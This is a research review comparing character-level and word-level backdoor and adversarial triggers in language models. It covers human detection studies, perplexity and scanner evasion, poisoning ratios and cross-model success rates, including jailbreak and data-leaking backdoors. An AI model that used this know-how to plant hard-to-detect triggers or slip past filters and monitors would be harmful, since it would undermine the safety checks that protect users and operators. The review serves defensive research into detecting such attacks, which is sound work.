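Character changes vary as much as word changes do. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from online texts written by people and compared them with the output of TextBugger, a program that makes typos and look-alikes by fixed rules. Participants saw a toxic comment and two altered versions, and chose the one a human was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means everyone prefers the collected spellings, the score was 0.71 for crowd workers and 0.70 for professional annotators.

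The readers trusted spellings such as "stuupid" and "faiilure" because they look like slips or emphasis and keep the sound of the word. They distrusted "sutpid" and "faioure". Some relied on what they had seen in Reddit and YouTube comments, and a few searched Reddit to check whether people really used a spelling. Their judgments had some basis. In Le and colleagues' test of offensive words, 82% of the collected spellings had been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters, compared with 52% of TextBugger's. In comments on online news, the figures were 56% and 7%.

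Both versions in each pair were misspelled, so the test can't show how either would compare with a clean comment or a replaced word. But it makes the score for typing errors in the study by Tonni and colleagues harder to interpret. Their program made its errors at random, and an attacker who used familiar misspellings might well have aroused less suspicion. The setting also matters, since "stuupid" would look more out of place in a contract than in an angry comment.

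How noticeable a typo is also depends on which word it is in. In *Adv-BERT* (2020), ten people looked for typos in 100 examples and were better at spotting them in words that had little influence on the model than in the words that influenced it most. The researchers attributed this to familiarity, since the less influential words tend to be common ones that people know by sight.

Readers rarely notice some character substitutions, even when the new character is on an ordinary keyboard. In the user study for *TextBugger* (2018), participants marked words that seemed suspicious. Nearly all the look-alikes they found were a zero in place of an "o", and they seldom noticed a one in place of an "l".

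### Punctuation that readers overlook

A character change can leave every word intact. In *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor whose trigger is a combination of ordinary punctuation marks that replaces the original ones. In news stories, for instance, exclamation marks and question marks replaced full stops and commas.

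Annotators read 40 triggered news texts mixed with 160 clean ones and judged whether a machine or a human had written each. The table compares this trigger with three others.

| Trigger | GPT-2 perplexity | Correct answers | Triggered texts found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | – | – |
| Rare string, such as "bb" | 82.8 | 90.3% | 75% |
| Inserted fixed sentence | 93.2 | 87.3% | 78% |
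| Whole text rewritten in a fixed grammatical pattern | 312.0 | 83.3% | 58% |
| Punctuation, at the start of the text | 91.4 | 82.3% | 37% |
| Punctuation, in places that BERT finds suitable | 87.1 | 78.3% | 32% |

The share of correct answers alone is misleading, because someone who answered "human" every time would have been right about 80% of the texts. The last column gives more informative but rough estimates, derived from the correct answers and F1 scores that Sheng and colleagues report. By these estimates, annotators found about three quarters of the texts with a rare string and about a third of those with altered punctuation, and wrongly flagged 6 to 10% of the clean texts.

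People found a character-level trigger far less suspicious than a word-level one. The word trigger was "bb", which is the easiest kind to spot, and the inserted sentence was about watching a 3D film, so the comparison didn't test a fluent word. But it still shows that people don't always notice character changes more than word changes.

Altered punctuation raised perplexity slightly more than the rare string did, but people noticed the rare string more than twice as often. GPT-2 gives a misplaced exclamation mark a low probability, while people tend to concentrate on the words and are used to careless punctuation. BAE shows the opposite mismatch, because its words are probable under a model but look suspicious to many readers. Using BERT to choose where to put the punctuation marks improved the result only slightly, from 37% to 32%.

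Sheng and colleagues probably made the punctuation trigger harder to detect by asking annotators whether a computer was involved. Someone can notice an odd exclamation mark and still answer "human", because enthusiastic punctuation doesn't suggest a machine. The punctuation might have attracted more attention if annotators had been asked to mark anything unusual, as in the *TextBugger* study. Typos are also less likely to make readers suspect a computer, because people make them too. Asking readers to find errors instead favours attackers who use synonyms.

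### What readers expect

Individual readers often disagreed about the same sentence. Tonni and colleagues had three people rate 315 of their sentences, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. For 23 sentences, one person was very confident that a human had written the text and another was very confident that a computer had altered it. Disagreement was lowest for unaltered reviews and highest for BAE. BAE also received the most ratings of 5, with 78, compared with 57 for typing errors and about 40 for each synonym attack, but it received slightly more ratings of 1 than typing errors did. Its replacements evidently range from blatant to natural. Three separately recruited native speakers disagreed about as much as the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

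Because opinions are spread out like this, the share of altered reviews that readers suspected depends heavily on the cut-off. If only a 4 or a 5 counts as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of them. If anything above 1 counts, they suspected 71%, and typing errors now drew slightly more suspicion than BAE (76% against 75%). Tonni and colleagues note that the second cut-off brings their result closer to the 60% found by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But it also means that readers suspected 61% of the *unaltered* reviews, compared with 21% in Dyrmishi's larger survey. Neither cut-off reproduces both of that survey's figures. Its participants really were better at telling altered texts from originals, as one would expect if their texts contained more changes.

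Fluency in English had a less obvious effect. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people with a professional command of English recognised 64.6% of the altered texts, while native and bilingual speakers and a third group each recognised 55 to 57%.

Readers' expectations about how many texts are altered also affect what they notice. Four fifths of the reviews in the study by Tonni and colleagues were altered, but the workers didn't know this. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers told a group of workers that most of the sentences were altered.

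| Version of the review | Mean, without this information | Mean, with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 2.42 |
| Synonyms (Alzantot) | 2.23 | 2.49 |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 2.24 | 2.58 |
| Typing errors | 2.55 | 2.70 |
| BERT's predictions (BAE) | 2.68 | 2.79 |

The warning did not change the order of the five versions, which makes the main result more credible. But it raised suspicion of the unaltered reviews the most, so the gap between them and the misspelled ones shrank from 0.50 to 0.28. People became more suspicious but no better at telling the versions apart. When the researchers falsely told other workers that altered sentences were in the minority, suspicion fell slightly.

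Outside an experiment, altered texts are rare and readers aren't warned about them. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 reviews on a website contain typing errors added by an attacker, and that moderators react as these workers did and report every review they rate 4 or 5. They would report about 3 of the 10, along with about 1,700 genuine reviews. If the attacker used synonyms instead, they would report about 2 of the 10, and if the attacker used BAE, 3 or 4.

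## What do side-by-side tests show across model families?

Whether character triggers or word triggers work better depends on the model under attack and the particular trigger. Fewer tests compare how easy the two kinds are to detect, and their results depend on who or what does the checking.

How often a trigger works depends on the victim model, while how detectable it is depends on the reader or the scoring model. If someone sends the same hotel review to a different victim model, the attack's success rate may change, but the text doesn't, and GPT-2 gives it the same perplexity as before. A trigger that "works across model families" may therefore have fooled several victim models, escaped several scoring models, or both. (Detectors that look inside the victim model, as density estimation does, are an exception, because their results depend on the victim too.)

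The same attack can succeed much more often on one model than on another. In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks and 12 large language models. The simplest attack, BadNets, inserts a fixed trigger. When used to make the model add unwanted code to its answers, it succeeded 22.7% of the time with Llama 2 7B, 39.0% with Llama 2 13B and 88.7% with Mistral 7B. In a test with news stories, it succeeded 27.4% of the time with the smaller Llama and 100% with the larger one, so two models from the same family can differ as much as two from different families. Because the trigger is fixed, a perplexity filter should treat the texts the same way whichever model is attacked.

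Other word triggers carry over well from one model to another. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, triggers of one to five words worked more than 94% of the time in every test on Qwen-7B, Mistral-12B and gpt-oss-20b. The three models also had similar rates of accidental activation. With triggers of three or more words, the backdoor activated by mistake on only 0.1 to 0.2% of ordinary requests.

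### Early tests on classifiers

In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues compared both kinds of trigger on BERT and on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the trigger was at the end of a review.

| Trigger | IMDb (LSTM) | Amazon (LSTM) | Short film reviews (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 98.9% | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| Invisible character | 99.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
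| Rare synonym | 96.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

A trigger word that was the same in every review succeeded almost 100% of the time in most tests. All these rates are high partly because half of the training texts contained a trigger, and rates this high leave little room for differences between the methods.

Chen and colleagues think fixed words did better than misspellings because the model could learn one constant pattern. Whether a trigger stays the same may matter more here than whether it consists of characters or words. They also tried using whatever word BERT predicted for a gap in the review. This trigger changed from one review to the next and succeeded only 50.3% of the time on IMDb, although it should be the most natural.

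They also attacked a model that translates English into German. Rare synonyms succeeded about 73% of the time, while invisible characters and two other kinds of trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Sun (2020), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, found the opposite order. With BERT and short film reviews, word triggers succeeded 100% of the time and character triggers 92.13%. Both lowered accuracy on normal reviews from 92.85% to about 91.9%. But Sun recommended character changes that produce another valid word, such as "her" for "hero". These are very different from an invisible character, which BERT's tokenizer always turns into the same marker for unknown text. Sun attributed the lower success rate to the difficulty of changing characters without changing the meaning, but didn't test this.

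Sun also ran a grammar checker on texts with nonsense triggers such as "cf", and the checker caught nearly all of them. Sun expected natural triggers to escape the checker but reported only how well they worked, not how often they were detected.

In *BadNL*, ten crowd workers compared clean and triggered texts, with 100 pairs for each of seven triggers. They gave a pair 2 points if the meaning was the same, 1 if the change was acceptable and 0 if the change was significant. Invisible characters, which left the two texts looking identical, got the best score. Triggers were easiest to notice at the start of a text and hardest to notice in the middle.

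An automatic score gave almost the reverse order. It came from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that compares the meanings of texts, and it put word triggers first and character triggers last. Chen and colleagues suggest that Sentence-BERT can't assign a meaning to a misspelled word or to one that contains an invisible character. A text that looked unchanged to people could therefore look heavily altered to a model. (The workers saw both versions and judged their meaning, so their scores don't measure suspicion.)

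### The omicron and the adjective

In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) compared a homoglyph directly with ordinary words as triggers. They attacked models that generate both text and images and treat an image as a sequence of tokens, much like a sentence. The backdoor makes the model add unrequested content to an image.

For each addition, they tested two triggers. One was a Greek omicron in place of the Latin "o". The other was a word that could plausibly appear in a request for an image: "proud" for a rainbow flag, "freedom" for the anarchy symbol, "smart" for a pear logo, "cool" for smoking and "tasty" for McDonald's advertising.

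The experimenters planted some backdoors through the training data, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, and others by altering the model directly. They then tested each backdoor on 1,000 prompts and had Google's Gemini 2.5 check whether the image contained the addition. These are the success rates for LIQUID and JanusPro, which both have about seven billion parameters:

| Addition | Planted through | LIQUID, omicron | LIQUID, word | JanusPro, omicron | JanusPro, word |
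|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow flag | Training data | 69.6% | 61.6% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Anarchy symbol | Training data | 57.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Pear logo | Training data | 41.4% | 34.4% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Rainbow flag | Model | 79.2% | 58.4% | 42.8% | 40.6% |
| Smoking | Model | 81.1% | 59.9% | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| McDonald's | Model | 45.4% | 46.4% | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| Average | | 62.4% | 53.2% | 53.3% | 51.8% |

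Across all twelve comparisons, the omicron trigger succeeded 57.83% of the time and the word triggers 52.52%. Each did better in six comparisons, but five of the six wins for words were by less than two percentage points. Almost 90% of the overall gap comes from three comparisons: the rainbow flag and smoking in the directly altered LIQUID, and smoking in the directly altered JanusPro. In JanusPro as a whole, the two kinds of trigger worked about equally well.

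People also rated the images, and only a clear "yes" counted as a success. By this measure, the omicron trigger averaged 53.5% and the word triggers 50.4%. In JanusPro, the word triggers did slightly better (46.0% versus 42.7%).

False activation rates don't distinguish word triggers from character triggers either, since the backdoored models added the unwanted content to at most 3.2% of images when the prompt contained no trigger. But in ordinary use, many people would type "cool" without knowing it is a trigger, whereas hardly anyone would accidentally type a Greek omicron in an English word. An attacker who wants to spread advertising or propaganda may prefer the word because innocent users would set off the backdoor themselves.

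### Where Emu3 differs

The order reversed when Braun and colleagues tested both triggers on directly altered versions of Emu3, another model that generates images token by token. The last column shows how often the unaltered model produced the same content when the prompt openly asked for it.

| Addition | Omicron | Word | Unaltered model, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow flag | 27.4% | 35.4% | 20.8% |
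| Smoking | 24.0% | 52.8% | 40.6% |
| McDonald's | 15.5% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

On Emu3, "cool" worked more than twice as often as the omicron, and "proud" also did better. The omicron was ahead only for McDonald's, which Emu3 could rarely draw even when asked to. On average, the words succeeded 30.7% of the time and the omicron 22.3%. Three comparisons are too few to show that Emu3 generally responds better to words, but they show that the omicron's small advantage isn't universal.

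The choice of model affected the results more than the kind of trigger did. When the backdoor came from poisoned training data, the word "proud" produced a rainbow flag 86.0% of the time in JanusPro and 61.6% in LIQUID, but only 17.4% in Emu3 and 16.4% in Anole, whose backdoor also had to add a message to the text. The gap between JanusPro and Anole is larger than any gap in the tests between an omicron trigger and a word trigger.

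Braun and colleagues attribute the omicron's advantage to its rarity. An omicron in an English word lies outside the distribution of text the models normally process, so it gives them a distinctive signal. A common word already has a meaning that affects the image, so the model has to learn a new response without losing the old one. This explanation is plausible, and early attackers chose strings like "cf" for a similar reason. But the experiments didn't test it separately, and it doesn't explain the results for Emu3.

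The two triggers differ in the number of changes they make as well as in rarity. In the prompts for the detection tests, the omicron replaced every "o", so a single prompt could contain several altered characters, while the word appeared once. A better test would vary the rarity of the trigger while keeping the number of changes the same, for example by comparing common and rare adjectives in the same position, or one omicron with one word.

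Another test compared five trigger words, ranging from "tobacco" to the unrelated "pillow". The experimenters altered LIQUID to respond to each word with an image of smoking and a matching message in its text. The attack affected both the image and the text between 62.6% and 66.8% of the time, and "pillow" (66.2%) did almost as well as "tobacco" (66.8%). The trigger therefore doesn't need a close link to the content, and an attacker could choose a word mainly for how well it suits the prompt. All five words are ordinary, so the test doesn't show whether rarity helps.

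### What four scanners caught

The same study also compared how detectable the triggers are. Braun and colleagues took 100 clean prompts and made a version of each with every trigger. They gave these to four scanners:

- Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta that looks for attempts to override a system's instructions
- LLM Guard's prompt injection scanner, which looks for the same kind of attack
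- InvisibleText, which looks for invisible, private-use and unassigned characters
- Gibberish, a BERT-based model that looks for meaningless text

The gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts with omicrons, 4 to 6% of those with trigger words, and none of the clean ones. The other three scanners flagged almost nothing. This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary words can be harder for software to detect than a homoglyph like the omicron, though the homoglyph is probably much harder for a person to see.

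The other scanners' failure is only weak evidence about the triggers. Two of them look for instructions such as a request to ignore earlier rules, and neither an omicron nor the word "cool" is an instruction. InvisibleText misses the omicron because the omicron is a visible letter. A simple check for mixed alphabets could do far better than even the gibberish detector's 70%.

The detector probably responds to the omicron because the altered words no longer match the ones in its training data. Braun and colleagues call the effect incidental. They didn't measure the surprisal of the triggers, so the result fits the language-prior explanation but doesn't confirm it. A detector with a different tokenizer, or one that first converts look-alike characters to ordinary letters, might flag far fewer of the prompts.

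The sample is also small. With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 70% could reflect a true rate of roughly 60 to 78%. Finding no false alarms could still reflect a true rate of up to about 3%, or 3,000 false alarms in 100,000 clean prompts. All the prompts came from the set for the anarchy symbol, which describes scenes such as a bus shelter with a poster. Longer or less tidy prompts from real users might give different results for both the omicron and the words.

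### Natural by one score and odd by another

Many studies use automatic scores instead of human readers to judge how natural a triggered text is. The most common are the change in perplexity, the number of new grammar errors and the similarity to the original text. These scores often disagree because each measures something different.

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) uses GPT-2 to measure how several triggers changed the perplexity of four collections of text. None of the triggers altered characters within words, but the results show how much the change in perplexity depends on the original text.

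| Change to the text | Short film reviews | Abusive and normal tweets | Machine-written statements | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, such as "cf" | +488 | +1,073 | +201 | +15 |
| Fixed sentence | −146 | −2,179 | +60 | +24 |
| Text rewritten in a fixed grammatical pattern | −133 | −2,603 | +27 | +149 |
| Text rewritten by GPT-3.5 in no special style | −363 | −2,829 | −47 | −18 |

Inserting the fixed sentence lowered perplexity in two collections, even though the result can look absurd. One film review became "routine, harmless diversion and I watch this 3D movie little else". Most readers would notice the interruption, but the reviews in this collection are unusual fragments, so even a misplaced sentence of ordinary words can lower their perplexity.

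The changes for tweets are so large because some original tweets must have had extremely high perplexities. A few extreme texts can strongly affect an average like this, so a fall of 2,179 doesn't mean that a typical tweet became much more natural. The rare string had the largest increase in three collections, but it raised the perplexity of news stories by less than the fixed sentence did.

Ranking the attacks by grammar errors gave a different order from ranking them by perplexity. Rewriting the tweets in a fixed grammatical pattern lowered their perplexity by 2,603 but added an average of 3.0 grammar errors per text, and the same method added 5.8 in the news stories. Inserting a rare string added fewer than one. Rewriting with GPT-3.5 removed between 1.1 and 1.8 errors, so it looked best by both measures.

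Rewritten texts scored lower on similarity to the originals than texts with inserted strings or sentences, because insertion left most of the original text in place. A rewritten text can be more fluent than the original and still differ from it in almost every word.

You et al. add that text can also be too tidy for its surroundings. For example, a polished sentence may stand out among careless tweets even if it has low perplexity and no grammar errors. Someone who knows how people usually write on the site might notice it, but a filter that flags only high perplexity would not.

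In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu and colleagues examined how consistent the scores were across datasets. BadNets and GBTL, an attack that optimises its trigger, changed perplexity and meaning by fairly consistent amounts. The changes varied more for CBA, which combines several triggers, and for UBA, which uses a longer phrase. *ELBA-Bench* treats consistency as a sign of stealth, but it is useful evidence only if the changes are also small. A trigger that raised perplexity by 50 in every text would be perfectly consistent and easy to detect.

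### Uncommon words in Hindi

In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared a word trigger with a sentence trigger in Hindi, but they didn't test character triggers. The word trigger was a valid but uncommon word, such as the Hindi for "rare" or "invisible", inserted at a random position in the text. The sentence trigger, which means roughly "I bought it last week", came at the end.

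| Texts | Trigger | Rise in perplexity | Similarity to the original (0–1) | New grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sentiment | Word | 0.08 | 0.997 | 0.91 |
| General sentiment | Sentence | 2.10 | 0.994 | 0.90 |
| Toxic and normal comments | Word | 1.59 | 0.991 | 0.89 |
| Toxic and normal comments | Sentence | 1.03 | 0.957 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | Word | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | Sentence | 0.36 | 0.970 | 0.91 |

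Layek and colleagues conclude that the word-level trigger is stealthier than the character-level one. On average, it raised perplexity by 0.57, compared with 1.16 for the character-level trigger. On the comments, however, the word-level trigger raised perplexity more, though it still did better on similarity. On the sentiment texts, it did better on perplexity and similarity but slightly worse on grammar.

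The good scores are partly a result of selection. The experimenters accepted a triggered text only if its similarity was at least 0.92, its perplexity rose by no more than 2.5, and it gained no more than one grammar error. They tried up to three times for each text and left it unchanged if every attempt failed. The table therefore describes texts that passed these limits, not the effect of inserting a word or sentence without checking. Even with these checks, both triggers added about 0.9 grammar errors on average, which is close to the limit and a lot for changes meant to look natural.

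Perplexity may be misleading here. For this measure, Layek and colleagues cite GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English and splits each Hindi letter into several bytes, some of which are easy to predict from the ones before. If GPT-2 did the scoring, these predictable bytes could have masked the effect of an unusual word on the score. A rise of 0.03 in Hindi would then not be comparable with a rise of 0.03 in English.

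Success rates also varied by victim model. The word trigger succeeded most often with XLM-RoBERTa, at an average of 57.4%, and the sentence trigger with Indic-BERT, at 68.7%. A third model, MuRIL, was the least vulnerable to the word trigger but not to the sentence trigger. These rankings are uncertain because the published table contains three pairs of identical results, which suggest copying errors rather than coincidence. In the film-review results, for instance, XLM-RoBERTa and Indic-BERT have the same word-trigger success rate (68.40%) and the same accuracy on normal reviews (89.80%).

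### Changing the scoring model

The Hindi study also shows why a single scoring model isn't enough to call a trigger stealthy. Layek and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2 in turn to remove training texts with higher perplexity than 95% of clean texts, and each time retrained the victim model on the rest. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the three victim models and three collections.

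| Trigger | No filter | GPT-2 | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 53.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Sentence | 62.3% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 26.3% |

Gemma-2B gave the best protection against the word trigger in eight of nine tests, and LLaMA-2 gave the best protection against the sentence trigger in six of nine. The sentence seemed easier to counter with LLaMA-2, with a fall of 36 percentage points compared with 22 for the word, but the word seemed easier with Gemma-2B, with a fall of 30 points compared with 26 for the sentence.

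These results are hard to reconcile with the tiny changes in perplexity. In the film reviews, the word trigger raised perplexity by an average of only 0.03, so a perplexity filter should have removed hardly more triggered reviews than clean ones. Yet filtering with GPT-2 cut the attack's success against XLM-RoBERTa from 68.4% to 34.2%. The perplexity changes may have been measured with a different model from the one used for filtering, or some of the fall may come from retraining, since the collection has only 2,479 training reviews and a model trained on a slightly different selection may learn the backdoor less well. Retraining after removing the same number of reviews at random would show how much the filter itself contributed.

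Results differed less between scoring models in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, which tested ONION with two scoring models on two collections of text. ONION detected 78.5 to 83.0% of texts with word-level triggers in every combination. That is far more than in the *TrapVLA* tests, where the triggers were fluent phrases, although the two studies also used different texts and counted detections differently.

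A defender could run several scoring models and flag a text if any of them scores it as unusual. For the Hindi data, this might combine Gemma-2B's strength at detecting word triggers with LLaMA-2's strength at detecting sentence triggers, and an attacker would need a trigger that every model scores as ordinary. But combining models can also increase false alarms. If each of three models flags 5% of clean texts, together they flag between 5 and 15%, depending on how many of the same texts they flag.

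## Are natural words harder for a model to learn as triggers?

A very common word can be harder to plant as a trigger than a rare string, especially if the attacker can poison (alter) only a few training examples. With enough poisoned examples, the difference often disappears. An ordinary word is also riskier for the attacker because other people use it and may accidentally expose the backdoor.

### Clean examples that contradict the backdoor

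Suppose a company trains a classifier on 10,000 hotel reviews, half of them negative, and an attacker adds 50 negative reviews that contain the trigger word but are labeled positive. Unpoisoned negative reviews that contain the same word are labeled negative, so they contradict the link the attacker wants the model to learn.

| Trigger | Clean negative reviews with it | Poisoned reviews with it | Share with a positive label |
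|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| An uncommon adjective | 5 | 50 | 91% |
| "small" | 300 | 50 | 14% |
| "the" | 4,900 | 50 | 1% |

If the model used only the presence of the trigger word to classify negative reviews, it would learn to rate those with "cf" as positive but not those with "small". The attacker would need more than 300 poisoned reviews to outnumber the clean reviews that contain "small".

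Real models use the whole text, so they can also learn from the trigger word's odd position or a fixed phrase around it. But if "small" appears where it naturally would, a poisoned review looks just like an honest review with the wrong label. Pretraining makes the attacker's task harder still, because the model has already learned what "small" implies about a hotel room but little about "cf".

### A DNA sequence that was too common

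The clearest example of this effect is in DNA models. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, trained two models to continue genetic sequences. They poisoned some of the data so that the models would continue a short trigger sequence with a fixed, repetitive one.

One of the models, GENERator, reads DNA in tokens of six letters. A trigger based on the TATA box, a sequence found near the start of many genes, never worked in this model, even when 2% of the training samples were poisoned. The trigger consists of two tokens, and the second, ATATAT, is the third most common in the training data. It occurs about 31 million times naturally and roughly 27,000 times in poisoned examples, a ratio of about 1,150 to 1. Two other triggers that did work ended in rarer tokens and had four to five times as many poisoned examples per natural occurrence.

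When the experimenters replaced the tokens one at a time, ATATAT affected the model's prediction 2.8 times as much as the token before it. The model therefore had to learn a new rule about what follows ATATAT, and millions of ordinary examples contradicted that rule. Poisoning raised the probability of the planted continuation's first token from 0.14% to only 0.21%, compared with a rise from less than 0.1% to more than 99% for the other two triggers.

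A slightly longer version of the TATA box trigger did work in a small Evo 2 model, which reads single letters. Single letters are far more common than ATATAT, so the frequency of individual tokens can't be all that matters. This model presumably responded to the whole string of letters, which is rare. (The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer.)

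In both models, a trigger sequence that appears in none of the training genomes took more poisoned examples to learn than a natural one.

### Two tests of stealth

Rare strings may be easier to learn, but they are also easier to spot. Yang and colleagues proposed two measures that show this trade-off. One is the detection success rate, the share of triggered texts in which their word-deletion check finds the trigger. The check marks 10% of the words in each text as suspicious, and a trigger sentence counts as found if more than half of its words are marked.

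For the false trigger rate, they insert a fragment $S_i$ of the trigger into clean texts whose correct label $y$ differs from the attacker's label $y_T$, and count how many get the attacker's label from the backdoored model $f$. The rate for the whole trigger *T* is the average over *k* plausible fragments:

$$\mathrm{FTR}(T) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(f(x + S_i) = y_T \mid y \neq y_T\big)$$

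Yang and colleagues used five fragments for each trigger sentence and tested the backdoors in BERT. "Three words" in the table refers to their own backdoor, which activates only when three ordinary words appear together.

| Texts | Rare word, detected | Sentence, detected | Sentence, false triggers | Three words, detected | Three words, false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 8.4% |
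| Product reviews (Amazon) | 99.5% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.3% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Tweets | 69.6% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 70.4% | 1.2% | 99.2% | 1.9% | 10.3% |

Each of the two existing attacks failed a different test. The check found most of the rare words, though fewer in the tweets and online comments, which already contain rare swear words. It almost never found the trigger sentences, but fragments of them set off the backdoor more than half the time.

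Some fragments of a trigger sentence activated the backdoor much more often than others. When the full trigger was a sentence about watching a film at a cinema, "I have watched this movie last weekend" activated the backdoor 93% of the time and "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" 40% of the time. A model without the backdoor gave the attacker's label to only 6 or 7% of these texts, so ordinary mistakes explain little of these rates.

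The three-word backdoor passed both tests much more easily. Its training data included correctly labelled texts with only two of the three words, which taught the model to respond only to all three. Clean examples that resemble a trigger can therefore make a backdoor more precise as well as harder to learn. But after further training on film reviews, a three-word backdoor planted with Yelp reviews worked only 40% of the time, while one triggered by a fixed sentence still worked 96% of the time. Two other three-word backdoors still worked almost as well after further training.

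The false trigger rate is measured on fragments of a trigger. A single word has none to test, so Yang and colleagues reported no rate for one-word triggers. The rate therefore leaves out the case where an honest reviewer happens to write the trigger word, which activates the backdoor just as it would for the attacker.

### How innocent users expose a backdoor

How often this happens depends on how common the word is. *The Model Plants the Trigger* counted words in three collections of chatbot conversations. The last column applies its figures to a service with a million rounds of conversation a day, where a round is one message and its reply.

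| Word | Share of rounds | Rounds per million |
|---|---|---|
| "explain" | 5.3–5.7% | 52,700–56,700 |
| "python" | 1.0–3.9% | 9,600–39,400 |
| "penguin" | 0.06–0.10% | 650–970 |
| "axolotl" | 0.002–0.005% | 21–46 |

A backdoor that responded to "explain" would activate tens of thousands of times a day. The counts include the chatbot's own replies, so fewer users than that would have typed the word. "Python" is four times as common in one collection as in another, so a backdoor that rarely activates in a general test might activate often on a service for programmers.

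Each of these messages would look innocent and contain nothing unusual for a perplexity filter to flag. But users would notice wrong answers, and an operator who compared the complaints could find the word they shared. Routine testing might also reveal the backdoor. In the hotel example, 300 of the 10,000 clean reviews are negative and contain "small". If the backdoor made the model label them all positive, accuracy on similar reviews would fall by up to 3 percentage points. A trigger word that appears in only five negative reviews would lower accuracy by at most 0.05 points, too little to notice.

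Some backdoors also activate when the trigger is absent. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) tested backdoors made by changing a model's weights directly. The backdoor tied to the word "here" activated on 61.3% of inputs without that word, compared with 2.3% for the one tied to "cf". The DNA backdoors also responded to near matches, activating between 26% and 86% of the time when one letter of the trigger was changed, depending on the model and the trigger.

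### Small effects in code, large ones in older classifiers

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of word frequency in more detail than the other studies described here. They used three models that write short descriptions of program code. The trigger was a line of code that never runs, and only one word in it varied. They tested 96 words, each in its own training set of 10,000 examples, of which 10 were poisoned.

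Rarer words tended to work better as triggers, but the effect was weak. The correlation between frequency and success was −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so frequency accounted for only about 1 to 16% of the variation in success. The correlation for CodeT5+ wasn't statistically significant, partly because every word succeeded more than 88% of the time. All 96 words appeared in 0.1 to 1% of the examples, so the test didn't include any very common words, such as "return", which appears in 77%.

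Wang and colleagues also tested six symbols that never appeared in the training data, including Greek letters and emojis. In 17 of 18 tests, the symbols succeeded more often than the average word. They caused no false activations in 16 of the tests and one in 10,000 in each of the other two.

Wang and colleagues conclude that rarer triggers also cause fewer false activations, but among the 96 words, the more common ones caused slightly fewer. The correlations between frequency and false activations were −0.25, −0.14 and −0.16, and only the first was significant. False activations were also very rare in all three models. The evidence for the conclusion therefore comes mainly from the unseen symbols.

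The effect was much larger in some of the film-review classifiers tested by Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*. They inserted the sentence "He is a strong actor" into reviews to make the classifiers rate them as negative, and also tried three synonyms of "strong". With 5% of the training reviews poisoned, the attack on a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, had these success rates:

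- "strong" (1,681 occurrences in the reviews): 33%
- "powerful" (980 occurrences): 42%
- "capable" (433 occurrences): 91%
- "vigorous" (18 occurrences): 100%

An LSTM seldom responded to the trigger word "strong" but always responded to the other three trigger words. BERT and RoBERTa responded to all four every time, so a word's rarity made no difference in these newer models. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that Yavuz and Gursoy tested each model on only 33 reviews.

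The models may also have learned the sentence as the trigger rather than the adjective. After training with "powerful actor", BERT gave a negative rating to every test review with "robust actor", a phrase the attack had never used, and RoBERTa did so 48.5% of the time. After training with "capable actor", neither model responded to "robust actor". A model trained on a natural trigger can therefore also respond to related wording, which would make accidental activations more likely, but it is hard to predict when this will happen.

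An earlier comparison, *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023), likewise found that rare strings such as "tq" had the highest success rates. Natural triggers that differed from text to text did about as well or slightly worse.

### Can any word work?

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) concluded that any single word can serve as a trigger, whether common or rare. They trained chatbots to begin their reply with "Sure" when a question they would normally refuse ended in the trigger. With about 50 poisoned examples, Llama models with one and eight billion parameters did this almost every time. The models went on to give a harmful answer less consistently, but that rate also levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples, whether the full training set had 1,000 examples or 10,000.

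The conclusion rests on only three triggers: "make", "xylophone" and a rare Chinese character. All three worked about equally well. With fewer than 100 poisoned examples, though, the share of replies to untriggered questions that began with "Sure" varied more from run to run when the trigger was "make".

"Make" is a common word, but it rarely follows a complete question, so its position may have made it as distinctive as a rare string. Testing the models on questions with "make" in its usual place would show whether they had learned the word or its position.

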